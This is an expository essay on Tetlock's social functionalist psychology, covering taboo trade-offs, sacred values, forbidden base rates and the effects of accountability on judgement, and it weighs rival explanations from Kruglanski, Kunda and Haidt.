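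Culture determines which form applies to what. Among the Moose people of rural Burkina Faso, neighbours gladly help build a house for nothing but would be insulted by an offer of wages, although they work for wages elsewhere. When the French colonised the area, their use of prices shocked the Moose, who developed a myth that French parents kept accounts and billed their grown children for raising them.

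### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

A taboo trade-off is a comparison or exchange that violates people's deep intuitions about what a relationship requires. Typically, someone applies market pricing to a relationship governed by another form. Fiske and Tetlock expect the offence to grow with the distance between the two forms, in the order shown in the table. Paying a friend for dinner instead of returning the invitation is tactless, bribing an official is corrupt, and selling a child is monstrous. The direction of the exchange also matters, since people may buy a present for a friend, but selling one that a friend gave them is crass.

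Fiske and Tetlock present this order as a general tendency with exceptions, such as Melanesian societies that seem to value equality above authority. The account may also become circular if researchers identify the form of a relationship only by seeing what offends people. To avoid this, they would have to identify the form first, for example by watching whether people normally keep count of favours, and then predict which offers will cause offence.

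The theory depends on separating two meanings of "incommensurable". Two things may be hard to compare because they have no common measure. A committee member who has to choose between research on malaria and research on medieval manuscripts faces this problem, but there is nothing shameful about trying to compare them. The comparison may also be incompatible with the relationship itself, which Fiske and Tetlock call constitutive incommensurability and summarize as "to compare is to destroy". A parent who is asked what price she would take for her son fails as a parent if she names any figure.

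Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that a sacred value can make a taboo trade-off easier by ruling an option out, even when the choice is upsetting. In their two experiments, difficulty and negative emotion followed different patterns. For example, someone who would never sell her vote can be disgusted by an offer and refuse it without having to think about it.

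A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, such as money against a house. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, such as one life against another. Tetlock's theory predicts that thinking for longer will damage a person's reputation in a taboo case but improve it in a tragic case, where taking time honours both values.

### Outrage and moral cleansing

Tetlock and colleagues tested these ideas in five experiments. They measured moral outrage by combining anger, harsh judgements of a person's character and the wish to punish or avoid that person. They also measured moral cleansing, meaning acts that reaffirm a value after someone encounters thoughts that violate it.

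For the first experiment, Tetlock and his colleagues recruited 127 students from political groups and identified 90 who held consistent libertarian, conservative, liberal or socialist views. The students judged five routine transactions, such as buying a house, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On seven-point scales, average outrage was 4.48 for the taboo transactions and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by any of the transactions, while socialists disliked even the routine ones more than the other groups did.

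The students also said how willing they were to campaign against a proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals who had already read about the taboo transactions averaged 5.68, compared with 4.35 for those who answered before reading about them. For conservatives the averages were 5.46 and 4.48. The order made no difference to libertarians or socialists, but there were only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists. Tetlock and colleagues think that merely considering the transactions made people feel tainted. They accept that the list of things for sale may instead have made the threat from markets seem more serious and the campaign more urgent.

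In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very hard and made it only after much thought. The table gives the average outrage at him across both choices.

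| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants were least outraged (1.51) when Robert quickly chose Johnny over the money, and most outraged (5.71) when he chose the money after long thought. They also thought worse of him when he took a long time to decide to save Johnny than when he decided quickly.

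An intuitive scientist could also take Robert's hesitation as a sign that he came close to choosing the money. But that counts against him only for someone who already believes that he should not have been weighing money against a boy's life. Participants preferred hesitation when he had to choose between two boys, so they did not dislike it in general. The experiment can't separate the time he took from the difficulty he felt, because the two always went together.

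Participants were also more willing to help a campaign for organ donation after the taboo version (4.88) than after the tragic one (4.06), and most willing when Robert had agonised over the money (5.33). Both versions mentioned a shortage of donors, and in the tragic one a second liver would have saved a child, so if participants had simply wanted to be useful, they should have been at least as willing to help after that version. Still, it is easy to say one would volunteer, and the experimenters did not check whether anyone did.

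The five experiments seem to have no direct replications, but studies of political conflicts have found similar reactions where people have more at stake. According to Scientific American, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues found in 2007 that adding money to a peace deal increased outrage among Israelis and Palestinians who would have to give up something sacred. These people opposed the deal less when the other side also sacrificed its own sacred values. In Tetlock's terms, money made the deal a taboo trade-off, while a matching sacrifice made it a tragic one. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that, among Palestinians who regarded sovereignty over Jerusalem as sacred, a larger sum caused more anger than a smaller one.

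Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes the same pattern in a study of Iran's nuclear programme. Some participants read about a deal in which the United States would reduce its aid to Israel and also pay Iran $40 billion. Those who considered the programme sacred expected less support and more anger among Iranians when the deal included money. This contradicts the economist's picture, in which adding a payment to an otherwise unchanged deal can only improve it.

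### Statistics that people refuse to use

Sacred values can also limit which facts people will act on. Tetlock and colleagues use the term "forbidden base rate" for a statistic that would improve a prediction but whose use offends a community's principles. In their third experiment, 199 students judged an insurance executive who was considering whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Each year, fire or burglary damaged 10 per cent of the houses in three of the towns and under 1 per cent in the others. Some students were told that the high-risk towns were 85 per cent Black, some that they were 85 per cent white, and some nothing about race. All the students thought they might have to explain their judgements.

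The researchers had already measured the students' views on race. Liberals who knew that the high-risk towns were mostly Black most strongly supported charging the same price everywhere, averaging 6.60 out of 9. The next highest average was 4.94, among moderates with the same information. Liberals were also angriest at an executive who refused to insure the Black towns. Conservatives answered much the same way whichever race lived in the high-risk towns, which is evidence against the theory that they use risk statistics as a pretext for prejudice.

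The liberals who rejected the statistics said that the company should not use them even if they were true. They usually did not dispute the figures, and they were no more likely than others to call them inaccurate or to argue that equal prices would be more profitable in the long run.

In the fourth experiment, 330 people played an insurance agent setting a price for a homeowner in a high-risk zone. They learned that the company needed to charge either $100 a year in low-risk zones, $200 in medium-risk zones and $1,000 in high-risk zones, or $430 everywhere. After naming a price, some learned that the high-risk zone was 70 per cent Black and the low-risk zone 10 per cent. When they could change their price, 27 of 52 liberals lowered it, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Eleven people raised it, nine of them conservatives.

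In the problem of the engineers and lawyers, people seem to ignore the proportions because a description distracts them. The participants here were given the proportions, often used them, and withdrew their answer only after learning about race. Their reason was evidently moral, but they were less clearly defending a sacred value in the strict sense. Nearly half of the liberals left their price alone, and the average cut was $190, a third of the $570 difference between the high-risk price and the equal one. Many of them may have treated racial equality as important but not absolute.

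Liberals who had unknowingly used the racially linked figures were more eager to attend events such as an African American art show and a rally for racial equality. Their combined score was 13.8 out of 18, against 10.6 for liberals who had heard nothing about race. They were also slightly more willing to help find a missing student, which does not fit well with Tetlock's view that people repair the particular value under threat. Having a chance to correct the price first did not make them less eager.

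### What might have happened to Jesus

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something else had been different. Tetlock and colleagues call it heretical when it applies ordinary cause and effect to events that believers think God intended. One such claim in the fifth experiment was that if Joseph had not believed the angel and had left Mary, Jesus would have grown up without a father and become a different person. Others concerned Judas, Pilate and the empty tomb. A comparison group judged general statements with the same logic, for example that a typical adult whose father had left early would have a different personality.

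Of the 225 students, the most fundamentalist Christians resisted the claims about Jesus most, averaging 7.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.4 for moderate believers. The fundamentalists were also more outraged by these claims (5.40) than by the general statements (3.31), and afterwards they expressed stronger intentions to support religious causes over the next year. Condemning an author who endorsed the claims did not reduce these intentions, so the fundamentalists did not treat one way of defending their faith as a substitute for another.

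Someone who believes God planned the life of Jesus has good reason to doubt that chance could have changed it, so their resistance could be ordinary reasoning from a religious premise. Their anger is better evidence of a taboo, but it may have arisen because the claims about Jesus, unlike the general statements, concerned a person the students loved. A stricter comparison would apply the same logic to someone the students admired but did not worship, such as a grandparent, to test whether speculation about loved ones is offensive in itself.

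### How sacred values bend

Robert's choice becomes tragic if the same money would buy hospital equipment that saves two other children, because he is then weighing lives against lives. Almost any large sum could save somebody, so whether observers see a taboo choice or a tragic one can depend on whether the description mentions only the money or only the people it could help. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reviews research suggesting that people who are outraged by taboo trade-offs often accept them once somebody redescribes them as routine or tragic.

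Organ sales are Tetlock's main example. About 90 per cent of the people he surveyed opposed markets in organs and in adoption, according to Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*. Yet Tetlock and colleagues report that people qualified their opposition to organ sales if they became convinced that the sales would save lives, the poor would get help to buy organs and nobody would have to sell one out of desperation. Fiske and Tetlock describe earlier work in which people were slightly less outraged when reassured that everyone involved was reasonably well off. At least some opponents were therefore objecting to the likely consequences, and evidence can change that kind of objection.

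Officials can also avoid censure by using vague language. Fiske and Tetlock give the example of a safety agency that says it would never put a price on life, although it has to decide which precautions are too expensive to require. This lets the public believe that nobody has weighed lives against money. Politicians may also pass the decision to a committee that few voters have heard of. Opposition parties have a strong incentive to expose such choices, unless they expect to take office soon and face the same ones.

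What people consider acceptable to buy and sell can change over time. Feudal lords held land sacred, but capitalists could later buy it. In the American Civil War, wealthy men could pay substitutes to do their military service, a practice that had become unacceptable by the First World War. People may treat a rule as timeless even though their great-grandparents would not have recognised it.

People who refuse to think about money when buying symbols of love can end up paying more, and sellers of wedding rings or coffins can profit from this. *The price of not putting a price on love*, which Tetlock co-wrote, reports three studies in which people buying such things preferred a more expensive option to an equally appealing cheaper one, searched less for lower prices and were less willing to negotiate. They went back to weighing costs and benefits when either love or money was absent from the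 decision.

### Are these values only pseudo-sacred?

Most research on sacred values has involved low stakes. *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) argues that people's deference to such values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody has unlimited resources for every sacred cause. Their choices then imply a price, even if nobody states it. If a road agency builds a $2 million barrier that should save one life but rejects an $8 million barrier that would also save one, it has implicitly valued a life at between $2 million and $8 million. Economists call this implied value a shadow price.

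"Pseudo-sacred" is a fair description of the claim that a life is worth infinitely much, because no one can budget on that basis. The term fits less well when the value is a refusal to make certain exchanges. A mother who would never sell her son can decline to spend her whole income on a safer car without contradicting herself, because her refusal is a rule about what parents do and does not imply any value for his life. An economist could reply that if she takes a better-paid job that means driving him further to school, she accepts a slightly higher risk to his life in return for money. That is correct, but it doesn't show that her rule is a sham, because she can keep it all her life and it rules out the transactions that would end the relationship.

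Some people also make great personal sacrifices to keep such commitments. *What Sustains Wars* describes a study in 35 Spanish prisons, where convicted jihadists felt as closely bound to their religion as they had at sentencing, almost five years earlier on average. Violent gang members felt less bound to honour than before. However, the prisoners rated themselves, and other Muslim prisoners also remained attached to their religion, though less strongly. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), two brain-imaging studies suggest that people do less cost-benefit reasoning when they think about fighting and dying for a sacred value, but the participants in both were chosen for their extreme views. The findings from the prisons and the brain scans need not apply to someone who merely thinks it wrong to sell a vote.

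For ordinary people, recent research has tried to measure how strong the reluctance is. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, ran two experiments in the Netherlands, on health insurance and on organ transplantation, in which people chose between policies. The usual model of such choices adds up the features of each option, multiplying the level of each feature (*x*) by its importance (*β*). Smeele and colleagues added a penalty:

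value of an option = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *τI*

Here *I* is 1 if the option is worse than an alternative on something sacred but better on something secular, for example if it means more deaths but a lower premium, and 0 otherwise. The penalty *τ* is negative if people dislike such exchanges. Paying more to save lives carries no penalty, because only the reverse is taboo.

This aversion to accepting deaths to save money appeared in both experiments, although it varied widely and some groups showed none. In one experiment, the usual model's estimate of what people would pay to save one more patient's life was about 3.5 times that of the new model, which includes a penalty for the aversion. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone thinks one extra death is as bad as a €2 rise in premiums, and also has a reluctance worth €5 to accept any deaths to save money. That person would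 accept a policy with one more death only if it cut premiums by more than €7. A model without the penalty would attribute the whole €7 to the value of the life.

With 100 extra deaths, the same person would need a cut of more than €205, and the reluctance would account for only about 2 per cent of it. This small share would fit the argument that deference weakens as the stakes rise, but it results from assuming a fixed penalty. People might feel worse about trading away 100 lives than one. Researchers could test this by letting the penalty vary with the number of deaths.

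Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic suggest that moral absolutes may be essential for social cohesion, even though a rational public would accept that trade-offs are necessary. If so, officials have a respectable reason to keep their shadow prices secret. But secrecy also prevents the public from correcting those prices. For example, an agency that spends $8 million to save a life on the railways while refusing to spend $2 million to save one on the roads could save more people for the same money, and the public won't discover this if it forbids the comparison.

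## Whether the evidence requires a social explanation

People often reason differently when they expect to justify themselves. Tetlock explains this by the role thinking plays in their relations with others. But a psychologist could accept nearly every result of the accountability experiments and explain them by processes within the individual mind, without supposing that thinking has a social purpose.

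### Four rival explanations

Suppose the grants committee member sounds decisive at home on Sunday and much more balanced in front of her colleagues on Monday. She may simply be watching her words. On this explanation, accountability raises her response threshold, so she needs more evidence before she will state a firm view, but her private opinion stays the same. Accountable people would report less confidence because a confident mistake is embarrassing, and they would agree with their audience because agreeing in public is easy.

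Another possible explanation is priming, in which encountering one idea makes related ideas easier to think of. Someone who hears that she will meet a liberal starts thinking of liberal arguments, as she might after reading a liberal newspaper. Those arguments shape her opinion even if she doesn't care what the liberal thinks of her. Tetlock's idea that attitudes shift through perspective-taking is similar, but the two explanations differ on whether hearing about the liberal would be enough or she must also expect to answer to one.

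Being watched also makes people nervous. In 1965 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of other people causes arousal, and that arousal strengthens whatever response comes most easily. Someone who has just declared a position can most easily think of reasons for it, so arousal alone might produce defensive bolstering. Arousal might also explain why accountability corrects careless slips more readily than mistakes about probability.

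Finally, accountability may be one more incentive to think hard, like a cash prize for the right answer. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski develops this idea most fully in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004). He starts from the need for closure, which is the wish for any definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. Fatigue and time pressure increase this need because they make further thought harder. People in this state seize on early information and then "freeze" on the judgement it suggests. Fear of being wrong has the opposite effect because it makes freezing seem riskier. An audience is one of many sources of that fear, so the theory needs no special account of approval.

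### Evidence that accountability changes thinking

One of the five kinds of evidence in Tetlock's reply is the confidential record of people's thoughts from the 1989 experiment. Tetlock and colleagues promised both accountable and anonymous participants that their written thoughts were untraceable. Those who wrote their thoughts before filling in the attitude scales had not yet been asked to sign anything. Yet people who expected to meet someone with unknown views wrote more complex thoughts. People who were only watching their words would have had no reason to do this in notes their audience would never see. A few participants may have doubted the promise, since they were expecting a taped conversation. Even if they all believed it, priming, arousal and incentives can also change private thinking, so the records are no evidence against those explanations.

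Tetlock also relies on timing. Accountability reduced errors when people learned of it before they saw the evidence, but not when they learned of it afterwards. This counts against explaining the effect by hedging or nervousness, because people who learned late had not yet answered and could still have hedged, and they presumably felt just as nervous while answering. But a cash prize announced after people had read the evidence would probably come too late as well, so the timing doesn't show that the explanation has to be social.

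His third argument concerns cognitive load, meaning anything that uses up the time or attention people need for thinking. Hedging is quick, so people who are only hedging should be able to do it in a hurry. If they are instead thinking harder, a deadline should remove much of the benefit of accountability. The evidence comes from *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983), which reports three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 women from Ashkenazi or Sephardi families who were training to be teachers. The experiments combined time pressure with evaluation apprehension, the fear of having one's judgement evaluated and found wrong. One concerned reliance on first impressions, one ethnic stereotyping and one anchoring.

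For anchoring, they used a method devised by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, in which people choose the likelier of two events. In a well-known version, one event is drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red. The other is drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 per cent red, replacing the marble each time. Many people prefer the second bet, apparently because they start from 90 per cent and adjust too little. Its probability is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. Many people also underestimate the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven such draws from a bag that is 10 per cent red, apparently because they start from 10 per cent. That probability is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent.

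Kruglanski reports that time pressure increased both the influence of first impressions and the errors in the anchoring task, while accountability reduced them. Kruglanski and Freund also expected time pressure to make more difference to people who feared evaluation. Suppose, using invented figures, that early evidence moves an anonymous person's verdict by 10 points too many, whether or not she is in a hurry. An accountable person might reduce this error to 3 points when she has time to think, but return to 10 when she has none. The deadline then adds 7 points to her error and none to the anonymous person's, because the anonymous person was not using the extra time.

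This pattern is hard to explain by caution. Arousal does not explain it well either, because a deadline should make people more nervous, and if nervousness improved their judgement, the deadline should not undo the improvement. But the incentive explanation predicts exactly this pattern, and Kruglanski and Freund designed the experiments to test a theory of that kind.

Tetlock's fourth argument is that some improvements are too specific to come from caution. Accountable participants in his own experiments remembered more of the evidence in a murder trial, which hedging can't explain, and predicted other people's questionnaire answers more accurately. He also cites *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), in which 247 undergraduates did a manager's paperwork exercise and watched a videotaped simulation over two weeks.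 Those who had to justify their ratings of employees' performance rated more accurately. In the dilution experiment, Tetlock and Boettger included conditions with only useful evidence to rule out a general reluctance to make extreme predictions.

Caution is sometimes the better explanation. When Hoffmann and colleagues required people to explain some of their estimates, accuracy and strategy stayed the same, and only people's confidence in those estimates fell. We would expect this result if accountability had affected only how sure they were willing to sound.

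### When the meeting never takes place

If people change their answers only to get through an awkward conversation, they should change them back once the conversation is cancelled. Pennington and Schlenker (1999), in *Accountability for consequential decisions*, told college students that a fictitious cheating case was real and that they were judging it for a student honour court. In one experiment, students who expected to explain their decision face to face to a court official recommended harsher punishment than those who expected to meet the accused student or nobody. In the other, those who expected to meet the professor who had brought the charge were harsher than those who expected to meet the accused.

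These differences appeared even when students learned, before writing down their decisions, that the meeting had been cancelled. Pennington and Schlenker conclude that the students had come to see the case from the audience's point of view while deciding, rather than just adjusting their reports to please it.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that people only adjust what they say. But the students thought the case was real, so they could expect the professor to hear about the punishment even if they never met. Cancelling the meeting spared them an embarrassing conversation but not the professor's disapproval. A stricter version would also assure students that nobody involved would learn what they had recommended.

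The result also fits priming rather well, since someone who has spent ten minutes imagining a professor's complaint may keep thinking about it after the meeting is cancelled. Sedikides and colleagues provide better evidence against priming. They had students grade their own essays, and a judgemental reader lowered the grades only of students who would have to defend those grades, so thinking about a severe reader was apparently not enough.

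Here is how strongly each line of evidence counts against each rival.

| Evidence | Caution in speech | Priming | Arousal | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex thoughts in confidential notes | Strongly | No | No | No |
| No benefit from late accountability | Strongly | Weakly | Moderately | No |
| Less benefit under time pressure | Strongly | Weakly | Moderately | No |
| Better memory and accuracy | Strongly | Weakly | Weakly | No |
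| Effects that outlast a cancelled meeting | Moderately | No | Moderately | Weakly |

Most of this evidence was gathered to test whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say, and it gives good reason to believe that their thinking changes. It does little to show whether that change depends on having an audience, or whether the prospect of a prize would also produce it.

### Whether accountability is just another incentive

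Kruglanski's own research shows that an incentive can make people seek more information even without an audience. In a 1987 experiment by Ofra Mayseless and Kruglanski, people tried to identify digits that flashed up too faintly to read easily, and could look as often as they liked. Those who would earn extra course credits for getting nine out of ten right looked more often than a comparison group. Those who had heard that intelligent people form clear-cut opinions looked least often. Fatigue can also reduce how much information people seek. In a 1996 study by Kruglanski and two colleagues, students playing a personnel manager requested fewer pages about a job applicant if they had just sat a final exam, and more if they were accountable.

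People may also think harder to protect somebody else. In *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985) found that first impressions had less influence when a mistake would harm the person being judged. Careful thought therefore does not require fear for one's own reputation.

The simplest incentive explanation, that accountability only makes people think harder, still fails. If it were right, accountability should have made thinking more complex in both halves of the 1989 experiment, but it made thinking simpler among people who had already stated their attitudes. In the honour court, students who expected to meet the professor punished more harshly than those who expected to meet the accused, and a general incentive to be careful doesn't explain that difference.

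Kruglanski has an answer to the 1989 result, because his theory also includes a need for a specific closure, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Someone who wants to believe that her first choice was right will stop thinking as soon as she finds support for it. But Kruglanski must then explain why having an audience would make her want this more. The obvious reason is that she thinks the audience will respect her less if she wavers, which is Tetlock's explanation.

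*Separating real incentives and accountability*, by the economist Ferdinand Vieider (2011), makes the most direct comparison between the effects of money and accountability. Vieider points out that experiments with real money often confound the two, since a participant who is playing for money may also feel that she has to account for her choices. He varied them separately. Some of his participants chose between a sure amount and a gamble, described sometimes in terms of gains and sometimes in terms of losses. For example, someone who has £50 might be offered a sure option described either as keeping £20 or as losing £30. People often prefer the sure amount in the first wording and the gamble in the second. Accountability reduced these reversals, while money did not. Money made people less inclined to gamble to avoid losses, but accountability did not. In a choice between simple and compound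 events like Bar-Hillel's, accountability led more people to choose the simple event, which was the better bet, and money had a weaker effect.

Money did more than accountability to reduce gambling over losses. If it were just a weaker form of accountability, it should have had a smaller effect everywhere. So the two differ in kind as well as in strength, at least in these tasks.

Perhaps experimenters do not usually offer enough money. Collins notes in *Incentives* that most experiments compare no stakes with small ones, but he describes an exception. Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) offered students in Kenya more than a month's income for good performance. The students took about 40 per cent longer over their answers, but errors such as anchoring and neglect of base rates shrank only slightly or not at all. Accountability does not do much to reduce neglect of base rates either. It did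 reduce anchoring for Kruglanski and Freund, but the tasks and participants in the two studies were too different for a firm comparison.

One version of the incentive explanation survives, in which the audience's approval is itself a reward. An economist could add approval to the expected-utility sum alongside money. The rule in the social contingency model, importance multiplied by feasibility, already looks much like value multiplied by probability. But to predict what someone will do, the economist would have to know what wins this audience's approval, whether the person knows that, and what she has already said to the audience. Tetlock varies these factors. The economist can keep the formula but needs the social theory to supply its inputs.

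An experiment could test the social explanation by crossing a prize for accuracy with the eight conditions of the 1989 experiment. A prize should make people think harder whatever their audience believes, and should give them no reason to shift their views towards those of a liberal or conservative audience. If prizes produced all three of Tetlock's responses in the same conditions as audiences do, the result would seriously weaken the social explanation.

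### Why one experiment rarely settles such disputes

Tetlock had reason to be wary of any supposedly decisive test, because he had twice examined disputes that lacked one. People tend to take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. Some psychologists thought people did this to feel good about themselves, while others thought they were reasoning sensibly from their expectation of success. In 1982 Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that the experiments were inconclusive, because supporters of either theory could accommodate nearly any result by proposing another motive, in the first case, or another prior belief, in the second.

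In 1985 Tetlock and Antony Manstead considered a similar dispute over whether people adjust their attitudes to impress others or to satisfy private needs. Someone who has written an essay against her own view may then move towards the essay's position, either to look consistent to the experimenter or because her inconsistency makes her uncomfortable. Comparing public answers with private ones does not settle which motive is responsible, because an audience can make private discomfort worse, and a person alone may still want to look good to someone she imagines. Tetlock and Manstead doubted that a strict choice between the two was useful and thought it made more sense to ask when each motive matters.

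### A goal for every error

The same flexibility is the main objection to social functionalism, because there is a metaphor for whatever the committee member does. If she is harsh to an applicant, she is an intuitive prosecutor. If she is lenient because the chair likes him, she is an intuitive politician. If she refuses to discuss the matter, perhaps she is defending something sacred. A habit's benefit also does not explain the habit unless something connects the two, just as holding up spectacles does not explain why people have noses.

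Tetlock's answer amounts to four tests that a functional explanation should pass. The proposed goal should address a problem that people regularly face, so that nobody can invent a goal to suit a single result. Researchers should be able to activate the goal without mentioning the error being explained, and the error should then grow. When people achieve the goal, or no longer need to pursue it, the error should shrink. The explanation should also lead to a correct prediction that does not follow from a simpler theory.

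The prosecutor explanation of overattribution does fairly well on these tests. Every community has to deal with people who break its rules. News that offenders go free makes people harsher, and a fitting punishment seems to keep their anger from affecting how they judge other cases. The evidence on the last test is weaker, because a committee that only wanted to reduce total harm would also become stricter when cheating seemed common.

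Even when a social explanation passes its tests, the underlying picture of people as politicians remains untested, because no experiment could refute it. Following Lakatos, Tetlock holds that research programmes like his can be exhausted but not falsified. Experiments can refute particular predictions, as they did in 1989 with the prediction that socially anxious people would shift their attitudes more than others. Researchers abandon the programme only when it stops leading them to anything new.

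This also fairly describes how psychologists treat the rival programmes, since no experiment could refute the idea that people are intuitive scientists. But the standard is permissive, because no one agrees when a programme is exhausted, and a determined supporter can always say that the next discovery is near. That puts more weight on whether the individual predictions were made in advance.

### Predicting whether accountability helps

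The model is most vulnerable here when Tetlock uses it to predict whether accountability will improve a judgement. Accountable people do more of what they believe to be good thinking. Someone who believes that a good judge considers every fact will use an irrelevant detail, such as that Robert plays tennis, while someone who believes that a good judge ignores irrelevant facts may be more careful to leave it out. A researcher who finds that accountability made dilution worse can therefore explain the result afterwards by saying that the participants valued thoroughness, and could have explained a reduction in dilution by saying that they valued focus.

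Researchers can avoid this by first measuring what people consider good thinking. A few weeks before the experiment, participants could read about two colleagues, one who uses everything in a file and one who relies on the few facts that matter, and say whose thinking is better. Then they would predict Robert's grades, either from his study hours alone or with some irrelevant facts added. Half the participants would be anonymous, and half would expect to justify their predictions to someone whose views they did not know. The researchers would publish in advance their prediction that accountability will increase dilution among people who admire thoroughness and reduce it among people who admire focus.

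People who admire focus may also be better at statistics. To separate the two, the researchers could assign half of another sample to read a persuasive case for thoroughness and half to read one for focus. The experiment would then have eight groups. If accountability increased dilution by half a standard deviation after one text and reduced it by the same amount after the other, about 63 people per group, or about 500 in total, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the effects were half that size, the experiment would need about 2,000 people.

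Four more groups could earn money for accuracy without having to justify anything. If they behaved like the accountable groups, effort combined with people's own ideas of good thinking would be enough to explain the results. A stricter test of the social part of the theory would be to tell some participants that the person they will answer to admires the style of thinking opposite to their own. People working for a prize should keep to the style they believe in, while intuitive politicians should lean towards the audience's.

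Brown's experiment in advertising agencies is the closest existing evidence, because accountability moved account staff and creative staff in opposite directions. But the two departments differed in many ways besides their views of good reasoning.

### Explanation by smaller parts

Suppose psychologists trace every step by which an audience affects the committee member and find only priming, arousal and effort. They would have achieved a causal reduction, which explains how something happens by the workings of its parts. Ontological reduction is the stronger claim that the thing is nothing more than those parts, so a complete science could do without the larger concept.

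Chemists can describe every step of photosynthesis, for example, from how chlorophyll absorbs light to how the plant uses the energy to make sugar from water and carbon dioxide. Biologists still need the concept of photosynthesis to explain why leaves grow towards the light and why a plant dies in a cupboard, because those explanations depend on what the steps achieve together.

Tetlock can likewise accept that accountability works through ordinary mental processes. Priming may bring liberal arguments to the member's mind on Monday and conservative ones on Tuesday, but the change happens because she answers to different people on the two days. The social description also groups together processes that seem quite different from inside, such as agreeing without much thought and searching hard for objections, because each is a way to keep an audience's respect.

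The analogy gives Tetlock less support on the question of purpose. Biologists know that plants have photosynthesis because natural selection favoured organisms that could feed themselves this way. Tetlock has good evidence that people adjust their thinking to audiences, but the experiments can't show why they came to think like this, which is a question for evolutionary theories of reasoning.

### Conflicts between functions

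Tetlock's own position is functionalist pluralism, the view that thought serves several functions and that none of them reduces to the others. A utility function could cover them all by treating approval, justice and sacred values as things people want, but only by adding a new term for each, such as the penalty that Smeele and colleagues added for exchanging lives for money.

The functions can also conflict. Suppose the committee member thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an applicant misspent his last grant. As a scientist she should report 40 per cent. As a prosecutor she may want to treat him as guilty to deter others, and as a politician she may want to say whatever the chair would find reasonable. A theory with several goals is more realistic than a theory with one, but it is also harder to refute, because a researcher can explain an unexpected answer by saying that a different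 goal was dominant. Tetlock can best guard against this by specifying which circumstances make each goal dominant, as he does when he says that news of unpunished offences makes people think like prosecutors.

The conflict between wanting a particular conclusion and wanting the truth is the hardest to interpret. The review chapter *Motivated thinking* distinguishes directional goals, such as believing oneself intelligent, from nondirectional ones, such as being accurate or reaching a clear decision. In 1990 the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer.

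Kruglanski describes a 1998 experiment by Peter Ditto and colleagues that fits this well. The researchers told all participants that they had tested positive for an enzyme, which was fictitious. Some heard that it protected against pancreatic disease, others that it made the disease more likely. The researchers also said that unusual blood sugar could cause false readings, which they described as either fairly likely or unlikely. People with good news thought the test equally accurate in both cases. People with bad news doubted the test when false readings were likely but accepted it as accurate when they were unlikely.

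On Kunda's view, the wish to be healthy pushed these people toward one conclusion, and concern for accuracy limited how far they went. Tetlock can reply that a dispassionate observer is an audience, even if imaginary. On this account, the difficulty of justifying a conclusion limits people, and accuracy matters because fair-minded audiences demand it.

The two views are hard to tell apart when the observer is dispassionate, because someone with no preferred conclusion can be satisfied only by a good argument. They make different predictions when the audience is partial. Suppose the people with bad news expected to explain themselves to an anxious relative who longed to hear that the test was wrong. If their basic aim is to be able to justify their conclusion, they should dismiss the test even when false readings are rare. If accuracy is a separate check, they should mostly go on believing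 the test.

Kunda's view seems more likely to be right when a mistake would hurt the thinker directly. A person who wants to cross a frozen lake needs to know whether the ice will hold, and persuading others that it will does not help her. Tetlock's view is more plausible for opinions on capital punishment, where a student loses nothing by being wrong but may lose a little respect by sounding foolish. Tetlock does not need to claim that all thinking aims at justifiability. His model treats the wish to understand as a separate motive from the wish for approval, and he would have to give up this pluralism if he made accuracy merely a way to satisfy audiences.

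## Other theories that give reasoning a social purpose

Participants in Tetlock's experiments expect to answer to somebody within the hour. The experiments don't show why people came to think with an audience in mind, or whether social pressure still affects them when nobody is about to question them. Since 2001, other researchers have proposed four theories that bear on these questions. They agree with Tetlock that people who look like poor scientists may be doing something else well, but they disagree about what it is.

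### Reasons that come after the judgement

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgement usually starts with a quick feeling of approval or disapproval. People reason afterwards, more like lawyers defending a side than judges deciding a case. In interviews about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, most people said nobody was hurt but usually still called the act wrong. In other interviews, about sexual morality, people often laughed or stuttered when they found they had no reason to give, but they kept their verdict.

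In Haidt's social intuitionist model, a feeling produces a judgement, and the person then looks for reasons to support it, mainly to influence others. Those reasons can change a listener's mind if they set off a new feeling, and a friend's opinion can change it without any reasons. People can also reach a different judgement privately, by reasoning or by imagining themselves in somebody else's place, but Haidt thinks this is less common. He also thinks logic seldom overrides a strong feeling, except among philosophers.

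Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised suggestible people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read the word "take" or, for others, the word "often". The participants then judged six mildly disgusting stories, and condemned the acts more strongly when a story contained their word. So an irrelevant feeling can make a moral judgement harsher. Because the stories were already unpleasant, the experiment is weaker evidence that feelings produce most moral judgements in the first place.

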